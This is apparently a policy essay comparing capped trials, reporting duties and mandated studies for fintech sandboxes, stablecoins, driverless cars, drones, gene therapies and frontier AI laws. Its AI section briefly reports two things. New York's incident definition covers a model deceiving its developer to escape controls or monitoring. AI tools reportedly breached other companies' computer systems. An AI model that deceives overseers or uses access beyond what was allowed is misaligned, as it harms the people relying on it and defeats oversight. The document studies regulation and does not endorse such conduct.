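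Neither study measured harm to consumers. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtain patents, but these too are benefits to companies. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare the complaints, losses and compensation of sandbox customers with those of customers of similar products, and the firms and the regulator hold most of those records.

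### Hilary Allen's criticism and the regulators' defense

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019), Hilary Allen, an American law professor, worries that the relaxed rules in sandboxes leave ordinary customers with less protection, and that countries and states competing to attract fintech firms will relax them too far. She also worries that regulators who work closely with the firms they have chosen may start to promote them. A critic in the *Financial Times*, cited by Cornelli and colleagues, argued that sandboxes can unfairly disadvantage firms outside them.

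The FCA replies that its work encourages "positive innovation domestically and internationally", in a 2019 statement that Hellmann and colleagues quote. Regulators also argue that sandboxes let them learn about a product's risks while it has few customers, and that firms must have safeguards before testing begins. On this view, firms without a sandbox would often launch to the mass market with less supervision.

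The regulators' case is strongest for the limited test itself, which resembles the small, reversible trials that supporters of staged permission favor. The evidence on fundraising does little to answer Allen, because investors can profit from a product that treats its customers badly. It may even strengthen part of the criticism. If investors treat admission as a mark of quality, customers may do so too, and may take less care with a product because the regulator is testing it. The consulting firm Deloitte interviewed participants and reported that admission had raised their credibility with both investors and customers, although the FCA insists that it does not pick winners.

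Only better records of what happened to customers could settle the argument between Allen and the regulators over whether sandboxes caused widespread harm or their safeguards prevented it.

### Stablecoins backed by their issuer's own tokens

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. Most issuers hold dollars or safe investments to back their coins. A few have instead relied on another token they created themselves, which works only while people value that second token. In May 2022 holders lost confidence in TerraUSD, a stablecoin that depended on a token called Luna, and the collapse of the two destroyed roughly $40 billion in market value.

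In the GENIUS Act of July 2025, Congress set up a licensing system for stablecoins used in payments and ordered a study of those that depend entirely on another token from the same creator. The study was part of a wider review of stablecoins outside the licensing system. The Treasury had one year to report on the coins' design, reserves, governance and advertising, among other things. Nothing in the act changes automatically if the report is late or the Treasury finds the coins dangerous.

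The act's licensing rules exclude many of these coins, though it doesn't ban them by name while the Treasury studies them. Once the main rules take effect, by January 18, 2027 at the latest, only licensed issuers will be able to issue a "payment stablecoin" in the United States. They must hold at least a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets for every dollar of coins, so an issuer that promises to redeem its coins at a fixed price could not back them with its own tokens. But a coin that nobody is obliged to redeem doesn't meet the definition of a payment stablecoin, so a project that relies on software and traders to maintain the price could avoid the licensing rules.

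The STABLE Act, a competing House bill, would have set a clearer limit by banning new coins of this type for two years while the Treasury studied them. The GENIUS Act instead limits them through its reserve requirement, and its study is only advisory.

### Europe's capped trial of digital securities

The European Union's pilot regime for distributed ledgers, which has applied since March 2023, combines caps, time limits and a review. A distributed ledger is a shared record kept by many computers, like those behind cryptocurrencies. Approved firms can use one to trade and settle ordinary securities, with exemptions from some of the usual rules.

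The limits apply to each security and to each trading system. A company's shares qualify only if the company is worth less than €500 million, and a bond only if the issue is smaller than €1 billion. When an operator admits a new security, the securities on its system may be worth no more than €6 billion in total. If their value later rises to €9 billion, the operator must start moving the business off the system. The permissions last up to six years.

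The law also required the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to review the regime by March 2026. The European Commission then had to recommend whether to extend the regime, change it, end it or make it permanent. ESMA reported early, in June 2025, when it had only three authorized systems to study. It recommended making the regime permanent with more flexible limits. In December 2025 the Commission proposed opening it to all types of financial instrument and raising the total cap from €6 billion to €100 billion. These changes require the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments.

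The caps may have contributed to the weak evidence. A firm has little reason to build an expensive trading system that can handle only small securities issues and may have to close after six years. From three systems, ESMA could learn that few firms wanted to take part on those terms, but little about how the technology would behave in a crisis or at a much larger scale. Raising the cap more than sixteenfold at once would lose much of the benefit of starting small. Several smaller increases, each dependent on how the systems had performed, would keep more of it.

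### Did caps do more than reports?

None of these studies led to a narrower permission. The law did not change after GAO's report, and the reviews of crowdfunding and the European pilot helped make the case for higher caps. From the first day, caps limited how much money people could lose, without anyone having to prove harm or win a vote. In peer-to-peer lending and stablecoins, registration and reserve requirements served a similar purpose.

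But a cap lasts only as long as officials want it to. In both crowdfunding and the European pilot, low use became part of the argument for expansion, although low use is not evidence of safety. Officials could guard against this by deciding in advance what a review must show before they raise a cap. The SEC, for example, could have waited until most crowdfunding companies were filing proper accounts before letting them raise five times as much.

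## What data the studies could obtain

Officials can cap a technology's use without much data, but they need to know how it has performed before sensibly raising the cap. Companies usually hold most of that information. What researchers can learn depends on who holds the data, whether the company must hand it over, whether the data covers normal use as well as accidents, whether there is a comparison group, and whether outsiders can check the data.

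| | Who holds the data | What the company must hand over | Normal use covered? | Comparison group | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, federal rules | Companies | Crash reports | No | Human drivers' crash records | Partly, since companies can keep some details confidential |
| Self-driving cars, California since April 2026 | Companies | Reports on crashes, stalled cars, mileage and some failures | Yes, through mileage | Human drivers' crash records | Partly, through published crash reports |
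| Drones at FAA test sites | Test sites and their clients | Logs of flights under the site's own FAA permission | Yes | None | Very little |
| Gene therapies | Companies and hospitals | Trial results, and serious side effects the company learns of | Only for patients in organized follow-up | Often none after approval | Partly, since patient records are private |
| British fintech sandbox | Firms and the FCA | Regular reports and a final report | Yes, during the test | None required | Very little |

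Studies of self-driving cars have the best comparison group, because police and insurers have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. The sandbox gives the regulator the closest view of a product in use, but the public sees little of what the regulator learns.

### California's reporting duty ended as use grew

Under California's 2018 rules, a company with a testing permit had to tell the DMV within 10 days about any collision that caused damage, injury or death. A company with a deployment permit, which lets it charge passengers, had no such duty, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *AB 1777* (2024). This duty therefore ended just as large numbers of people began to use the cars. The DMV also lost a regular opportunity to ask for more data, because testing permits expire every two years and deployment permits do not expire.

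The gap in crash data was smaller than the rules suggest. The California State Assembly's staff found that companies kept sending crash reports to the DMV anyway, and federal rules required them to report crashes to NHTSA. But nobody had to report a car that stalled in traffic. The DMV learned of these cases from social media and the news, and San Francisco from emergency calls. The city's transportation authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the cases, because many people would not think to call 911 about a stalled car.

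At the Assembly's hearing in June 2026, a legislator asked whether the DMV had enough data to say self-driving cars were safer. Bernard Soriano of the DMV replied that it was "still too early to definitively say", although the trend looked good, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). His colleague Miguel Acosta said the department's data came mainly from testing. It covered about 983 collisions since 2014, and in roughly 40% of them a human driver had hit the self-driving car from behind. Companies reported 927 crashes nationwide to NHTSA in a single recent year.

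The state's regulator still could not answer the legislator's question after 12 years of mandatory reports, but Teoh and colleagues could answer it for Waymo, at least for injuries, because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Accounts differ even on how often the DMV has acted against companies. The Assembly's staff wrote that the department had taken only two actions, while Acosta counted three revocations and 14 suspensions since 2014.

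### Why disengagement reports mislead

California also required companies with testing permits to report disengagements once a year. A disengagement happens when a car leaves automated mode because the technology fails or safety requires the test driver to take over. Companies had to give the reasons and the miles driven in automated mode, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement and rank the companies.

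Ranking self-driving car companies by how often their test drivers take over partly measures how cautious the drivers are. Suppose two companies have equally good software and each drives 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait for clear danger, and they take over five times. The second company looks ten times better, although its testing is more dangerous. A company can also improve its ranking by choosing quiet roads.

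The reports became even less useful once companies removed the driver. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, companies did not count a disengagement when nobody was in the car, even if a remote operator had to take over. A company could therefore report fewer disengagements by replacing the driver with a remote operator. The figures could still show whether one company was improving, but only if its routes and its instructions to drivers stayed the same.

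### The vetoed bill and the 2026 rules

In 2024 the legislature passed AB 3061, which would have required companies to report collisions and disengagements from July 31, 2025, and to file quarterly totals of miles driven, stalled cars and traffic citations. The DMV would have had 90 days to publish each report.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 27, 2024, the same day he vetoed the bill on driverless trucks. In his veto message, published in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), he supported the aim but called the timetable "infeasible" for the DMV and noted that draft rules already covered many of the same concerns. The DMV finished those rules in April 2026, about nine months after reporting under the bill would have begun, which suggests that the timetable was tight. But Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California by September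 2025, so the state missed data from a period of heavy use.

The new rules drop disengagement reports and require five other kinds.

| Report | What a company must report | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The same information, in the same format, as NHTSA requires | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Testing and deployment |
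| System failures | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | A car slows sharply on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour | Testing only |
| Mileage | Total miles traveled | Testing and deployment |

The immobilization reports fill the largest gap in the data. A company must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Officials could use these reports to compare a citywide failure, like the one during San Francisco's 2025 blackout, with ordinary breakdowns.

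The reports on system failures may be less informative. They depend on a test driver taking over, so they will contain little about cars with nobody inside. They may also leave out poor driving by a car whose equipment is working normally.

Hard braking matters because a car that stops for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind. The Assembly's staff cited a study in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA investigated Cruise over hard braking and closed the case in 2024, after the company changed its software. Under California's new rules, however, a company can still stop reporting hard braking when it moves from testing to deployment. The speed limit threshold also excludes many city streets.

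### Why a crash count is not a crash rate

Without mileage data, crash reports cannot show how dangerous a fleet is. But when the California Assembly Transportation Committee's staff reviewed a proposal for quarterly mileage reports in 2024, they wrote that it was "unclear what value this data would have to the DMV".

Suppose company A reports 40 crashes in a year and company B reports 10. The crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles:

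| | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40 | 20 million | 2 |
| Company B | 10 | 2 million | 5 |

Company B has a quarter of company A's crashes but two and a half times its crash rate. If company A had instead driven 4 million miles, its rate would be 10 and it would be the more dangerous of the two. The crash counts are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which company is more dangerous. Company A has the lower rate only if it drove more than four times as far as company B, and checking that requires the mileage.

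The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a fleet's crashes double while its mileage triples, newspapers can truthfully report twice as many crashes even though crashes per mile have fallen by a third.

The California State Assembly's briefing lists 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Lacking mileage for each state, it infers from these counts that companies operate mainly in those three. That is a reasonable guess, but the same counts can't then show how safely the cars drive there. The briefing also gives Waymo's mileage in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, but dividing the crash totals by that figure would not give a meaningful crash rate, because the totals cover other companies and other years.

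A fair comparison requires data on where and when the cars drove as well as their mileage, because a mile on an empty freeway is easier than a mile downtown.

### The federal crash order and its 2025 changes

NHTSA ordered companies to start reporting crashes in June 2021, using its general power to demand information about possible safety defects. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reports that the agency served the order on 108 companies and that some reports were due within 24 hours. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive the car themselves, and driver assistance systems, which a human must supervise. A crash is covered only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, calls the order NHTSA's main structured source of timely,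 mandatory data on these systems.

NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025, with effect from June. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the main changes for automated cars:

- Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to a hospital or involve a pedestrian. The one-day deadline is gone.
- Less serious crashes go into a monthly report.
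- If another vehicle hits an automated car and causes no more than about $1,000 of damage, the company usually does not have to report it.
- A company with no crashes in a month no longer has to file a report saying so.

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. After reviewing thousands of reports, the agency thinks minor crashes rarely lead to an investigation. That is plausible for any single crash, but a series of minor rear-end collisions could reveal a pattern of braking too hard. Without monthly reports from every company, it is also harder for outsiders to tell a company that had no crashes from one that failed to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) criticized the changes for doing little about underreporting.

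The order has never required companies to report how many cars they operate or how far the cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers that the crash counts are therefore not adjusted for either. When commenters asked for mileage in 2026, the agency replied that the order was an early-warning system for defects, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

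This is a good answer if the aim is to find defects, since one strange crash may justify an investigation. But a legislature that wants to know whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers cannot find out from the order. NHTSA's other objection, that mileage reports would add to companies' work, is weak. The agency expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated cars. If each also filed four mileage reports a year and spent two hours on each, the time NHTSA assumes for a crash report, the total would be 536 hours, or less than 3% of the current reporting burden.

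NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has said it will consider requiring data on fleet sizes and mileage, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. But it has withdrawn its proposed AV STEP evaluation program, the law firm Sidley reports.

The crash reports have other weaknesses. Companies have to report only the crashes they know about, so a company whose cars record and transmit more data may report more crashes than a competitor with equally safe cars. This matters most for driver assistance systems, because private owners may never tell the manufacturer about a crash. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Teoh and colleagues read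 the written accounts to decide which crashes were serious enough to count, so outsiders cannot repeat their method for a company that withholds them.

### A national repository with a time limit on mileage

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would make some of the missing mileage data public. As introduced in February 2026, the bill would create a national repository of crash data and require manufacturers to report every quarter how far their cars had driven in automated mode. But the mileage reports would end five years after NHTSA issued the rule, so, like California's old crash reports, they could stop just as use was growing fastest.

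The bill would also require less crash data than NHTSA collects now. The existing federal order would no longer apply to automated cars. Companies would have to report only the serious crashes that they now report within five days, and they would have at least 10 days after learning of a crash to do so. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated cars, and the 2,615 that concern less serious crashes, nearly half, would no longer be required.

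States could see the repository's data if they protected confidential information, but they could not impose different reporting rules for the crashes it covers. California's new rules would keep companies reporting crashes even if NHTSA cancelled its order, and the bill would largely remove that safeguard. Uniform rules would save companies work and make data from different states easier to compare, but they would also leave every state dependent on what the federal government chose to collect.

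The bill mandates a study in which the transportation secretary would have to recommend, within four years, any new safety standards that automated cars need. The study would be advisory, but it could probably use several years of mileage data, which the Florida and Michigan reports never had.

Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February. One of the bill's two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against that draft, though she expected Congress to agree on a law eventually.

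### Drones: 15,000 test flights and no plan to analyze them

The FAA's drone test sites recorded uneventful flights as well as accidents, while the federal crash order covers only crashes. Staff at the seven sites entered each flight's duration, the type of drone, any accident and whether the drone flew beyond the operator's sight. An analyst could have used these records to find out whether some drones or conditions led to more accidents per flight.

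GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) found that the sites had carried out about 15,000 test flights since 2015, but the FAA had no plan for analyzing the data. In 2016 the agency had intended to identify trends by that September and share them. By 2019 it had used data from the sites directly in only a few cases. One was a noise standard, and that data did not come from the flight log. FAA officials told GAO that they had concentrated on meeting the legal requirements of the 2012 act, which included a final report to Congress. Congress extended the test program twice, which moved the report's deadline to December 2023. While the program continued, no deadline required the FAA to analyze the flights.

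The FAA required its drone test sites to log flights made under a site's own permission, but not other flights. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), the sites received no federal money, and the FAA said it could not tell them what to research. Paying clients mostly chose what to test, so the flights were not a representative sample of how companies would use drones. The FAA's agreements with the sites had no terms on sharing data, though its agreements with other research partners often did.

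Informal evidence had more effect than the log. FAA officials saw that the sites flew safely under broad permissions, which gave them the confidence to let other operators fly over larger areas. The test program therefore helped loosen the rules, although nobody had analyzed its main body of data.

GAO made two recommendations in January 2020, and the FAA carried out both that year. It produced a data analysis plan in September and added more information about the program to its website. GAO then closed the recommendations as implemented. But the FAA still had to carry out the plan, and it had already failed to follow its plan from 2016. GAO's follow-up does not identify any rule that the FAA changed because of the flight data.

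### Gene therapies: following patients for up to 15 years

The FDA has better access to data before approval than the other regulators. A company that wants to sell a gene therapy must submit detailed trial results, which the agency's staff can reanalyze. This access allowed FDA reviewers to challenge Peter Marks's reading of the Elevidys trial. Outsiders can read the memos in which they disagreed but cannot examine individual patients' records.

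After treatment, the problem is keeping track of patients. FDA guidance recommends following trial participants for up to 15 years if a therapy inserts genes into their DNA, as Skysona does. For the type of virus used in Elevidys, which mostly doesn't alter the patient's DNA, it recommends up to five years. In the later years of a 15-year study, the yearly check may be only a phone call or a questionnaire.

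Studies can lose track of patients who move, change doctors or stop answering. Suppose doctors treat 100 children and can still find 80 of them after ten years, of whom eight, or 10%, have developed cancer. The number of cases among all 100 children could be from eight to 28, depending on what happened to the missing 20. Assuming that they resemble the others is risky. Some families may have stopped responding because their child was well, and others because their child had died.

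For patients treated after approval, companies can set up registries, in which hospitals record patients' health over time. Doctors and patients can also voluntarily report side effects directly to the FDA, and companies must pass on the serious cases they learn about. Like crash counts, voluntary reports show that harm occurred but not how many people were unharmed. A gene therapy company can at least work out how many patients were treated, because it knows how many one-time doses it has shipped. The number of side effects remains uncertain, since doctors and patients may not report them.

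Registries usually have no untreated comparison group, which matters more for some outcomes than for others. Blood cancer is so rare in children that ten cases among 67 boys who received Skysona were alarming without any comparison group. It is much harder to tell whether a treatment has slowed the loss of muscle strength in boys with Duchenne, because they decline at different speeds anyway. Registries are therefore better at detecting rare, severe side effects than at showing that a treatment works.

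### Fintech: what supervisors see and outsiders do not

A regulator has a simple way to obtain data from firms in a sandbox, since it can end the test of any firm that doesn't cooperate. Firms in the British sandbox send the FCA reports that can cover satisfied customers as well as complaints, so the agency can calculate how often something goes wrong. But because the tests are short and involve few customers, the agency may not see rare problems.

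Researchers can obtain far less data than the FCA. British law generally prohibits the FCA from disclosing confidential information about a firm without consent, and an official who does so can face prosecution. This probably helps explain why Cornelli and colleagues and Hellmann and colleagues studied investment and company growth but not customers' losses. After a firm leaves the sandbox with full permission, the FCA can still demand information from it, but the firm no longer reports as closely as it did during the test, even as it takes on more customers.

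American crowdfunding is more open because companies must file their accounts and annual reports publicly. Mercer Bullard could therefore show that many companies had not made the required filings, without asking the SEC or the companies for access. Outsiders cannot detect missing filings when reports go only to a supervisor.

### The companies' case for secrecy, and the replies

Companies argue that detailed reports can reveal trade secrets. A written account of a crash might explain how a car's software classifies objects, and mileage by city might reveal where a company plans to expand.

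Some of these secrets deserve protection, but total mileage reveals little about how a car works. A regulator could also delay publication by a few months, which would make the figures less useful to competitors but nearly as useful for measuring safety. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, already publishes its mileage, so it can evidently tolerate disclosure. But Waymo has a good record, and if only companies with good records publish, the industry will look safer than it is.

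Privacy is a stronger reason for secrecy, especially in medicine. If only a few dozen children in a country have a disease, a patient's age and hospital may be enough to identify the family. A crash report with an exact time and place could reveal where a passenger was going. But regulators can remove such details without hiding the whole report. NHTSA publishes the month of a crash instead of the day and withholds part of the vehicle's identification number. If removing details would make the data useless, the regulator could let approved researchers examine the full records under a duty of confidentiality.

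Companies also fear misleading comparisons, with some justification. Crash counts make the largest fleet look worst, and disengagement reports make cautious testing look bad. But withholding data doesn't prevent these comparisons, because people will use whatever figures they can find. Publishing every company's mileage would help a company that seems dangerous only because it drives the most.

Critics have also asked for independent verification of the crash reports. NHTSA refused in 2026, arguing that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it already looks for missing crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Verification would cause that delay only if someone checked each report before the company submitted it. An auditor could instead examine a random sample of a company's internal records months later and estimate what share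 of its crashes it had failed to report.

Officials are sometimes more protective of companies' data than the companies are. The FAA told GAO that it was wary of publishing more about the drone test sites, partly because the data might belong to the companies that flew there. But representatives of all seven sites and most of the 18 users GAO interviewed said that more information about the research would help them.

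## Frontier AI: what the law permits and what studies it orders

Legislatures have mostly ordered studies of frontier AI without first authorizing it. No US law requires a company to get permission before it releases a general-purpose AI model, so release is lawful by default. Self-driving cars had a similar legal status in Florida before 2012. The reports that legislatures order on AI models therefore cover a technology that people already use.

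Commercial drones, gene therapies and California's robotaxis all needed approval, so a missing rule or report could hold them back. AI developers usually need no permission to release a model, so there is none to withhold, withdraw or let expire. To make a study of AI binding, legislators would first have to ban the release of untested models or let an agency stop a model that tests badly.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Evidence it produces | Can it stop a release? |
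|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Companies' risk summaries and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Only if a large developer hasn't registered |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Companies' risk assessments, and tests by the EU's AI Office | Yes |
| Colorado's SB26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Notices to people affected by automated decisions | No |
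| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Classified tests of hacking ability | No |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Under way | Documents and testimony | Only through a later order or settlement |

### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model. The report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't prohibit release at any level of risk, so a company can publish a worrying assessment and release the model anyway.

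Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must send the office confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. The law exempts the incident reports and the internal-use assessments from California's public records act, according to the text on the legal database CounselStack.

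SB 53 orders four pieces of work from state agencies by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*:

- The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual, anonymized reports on critical safety incidents.
- The attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports.
- The Department of Technology must begin an annual review of which models and developers the law covers.
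- The Government Operations Agency must report on how to run CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

All four are advisory. The incident report goes to the legislature and the governor. The state's official register (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) lists it as due every January with no end date. Listing a report may do little to get it filed, since CalMatters found that most of the reports California agencies owed in 2024 were not on file.

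The public will see only combined figures from which the office has removed anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The office and the attorney general can pass individual incident reports on to legislators but don't have to, and the law requires them to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security first.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, after lawmakers brought it closer to California's law, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that ban, which was the clause that could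 most directly have stopped a release after an unfavorable risk assessment.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. When they release one, they must also summarize the assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They can publish this summary on the day of release, leaving outsiders no time to object beforehand.

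The definition of a frontier model depends on computing power, so it can miss a highly capable model that a company trained efficiently. California's annual review of its definitions could draw attention to that problem, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

A New York developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so if the framework promises not to release a model that fails a certain test, the company's own assessment gains some legal force. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies.

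The act sets one condition on release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, renewing it every two years and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement must list names, addresses, major owners and contact details. A new office within the state's financial regulator enforces the act and can ask for more information, so it might eventually request safety evidence. But the act does not require the office to judge a model before accepting the statement.

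New York's incident reports are due within 72 hours, much sooner than California's. From January 2028, the office must also publish an annual report with anonymized incident data and any recommended changes to the act. This gives legislators a regular occasion to revise the law, though they can ignore the recommendations.

### What counts as an incident

Both states' annual reports will depend on what companies must disclose, and New York defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers four kinds of event:

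1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
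4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Serious events that fall well short of a catastrophe can be outside New York's definition. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' computer systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A breach like this would apparently count only if it injured someone, caused enormous losses or involved the fourth kind of deception. The theft of a model's weights would not count by itself either. An annual report could therefore list no incidents even if there had been many near misses.

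A narrow definition lets the office give each report proper attention and makes companies less likely to bury a dangerous event among hundreds of trivial ones. But near misses are often the best early evidence about rare disasters, and companies will probably report fewer of them if reporting is voluntary.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest power to stop a frontier model. Companies don't need a license to release a model, but since August 2025 providers of general-purpose models have had to document them. Providers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

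The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information from a provider and run its own tests of a model. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. An evaluation by the AI Office can therefore lead to a restriction without a new law, but the Commission has to decide to act, as the FDA does after a failed trial.

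The act treats "high-risk" AI systems differently, requiring study before authorization. These systems serve sensitive purposes, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, and may include a frontier model as a component. Before selling one, its provider must show that it meets requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, although for most of these systems the provider carries out the assessment itself.

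The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but a new regulation postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into other products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains.

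An unfinished report kept driverless cars off the road in Washington, D.C., whereas unfinished standards in the EU delayed a restriction, so companies can go on selling high-risk AI systems without the new assessments. Supporters of the delay can fairly argue that a company cannot reliably prove it meets a requirement that has no technical specification. But legislators could have started with the duties that did not depend on the standards.

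Although the same regulation relaxed some rules, it also added prohibited uses of AI and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The AI Act also has a conventional study clause, which, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can propose amendments, but the European Parliament and the member governments must approve them. Legislators changed the high-risk deadlines three years before the first full report was due.

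### Colorado removes its impact assessments

Colorado regulates the use of AI in important decisions about people, not the release of frontier models. Its 2024 law would have required companies using high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact and set up risk-management programs. Legislators replaced the law before it took effect, so no company had to produce an assessment under it.

The replacement, SB26-189, removes the assessments, the risk programs, the reports to the attorney general and the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. EPIC, a privacy organization, regards these as important protections. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system has contributed to a major decision about them. People who receive an unfavorable decision can correct wrong information and, in some cases,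 ask for a human to reconsider it.

A study helped loosen the Colorado law. A bipartisan legislative committee examined worries about overregulation and recommended the changes in its report, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The legislature acted on the report, which rarely happened with the studies in the earlier cases, but companies will produce less evidence as a result. Notices and appeals may reveal individual mistakes, but finding discrimination usually requires comparing many decisions across groups, which an impact assessment could have done.

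Outside pressure may have mattered more than the report. The AI company xAI had sued over the 2024 law, and the attorney general had agreed to suspend enforcement while a court considered the company's request to block it. President Trump had singled out the Colorado law in a December 2025 executive order that created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the governor signed the new law on May 14, 2026 in response to these developments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

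### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress has considered replacing state laws with a national one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose them.

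The draft would also require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, which would be more frequent outside scrutiny than California or New York requires. Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the 269-page draft, some of them within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

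The three-year limit is a sunset clause on a ban on regulation. Congress put a similar clause on its ban on regulating spaceflight, then renewed that ban eight times. While the three-year ban was in force, California and New York could lose much of the data they are about to start collecting, depending on what courts counted as a law "targeting" development.

In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune have negotiated a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized its terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

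This would be the first US law to let the government stop a frontier model because of test results. Its force would depend on details the senators had not settled, including how much power the government would have and who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. If companies ran the tests alone, the government would have to rely mainly on evidence from the company that wanted to sell a model when deciding whether to block it.

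By late September the negotiations had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

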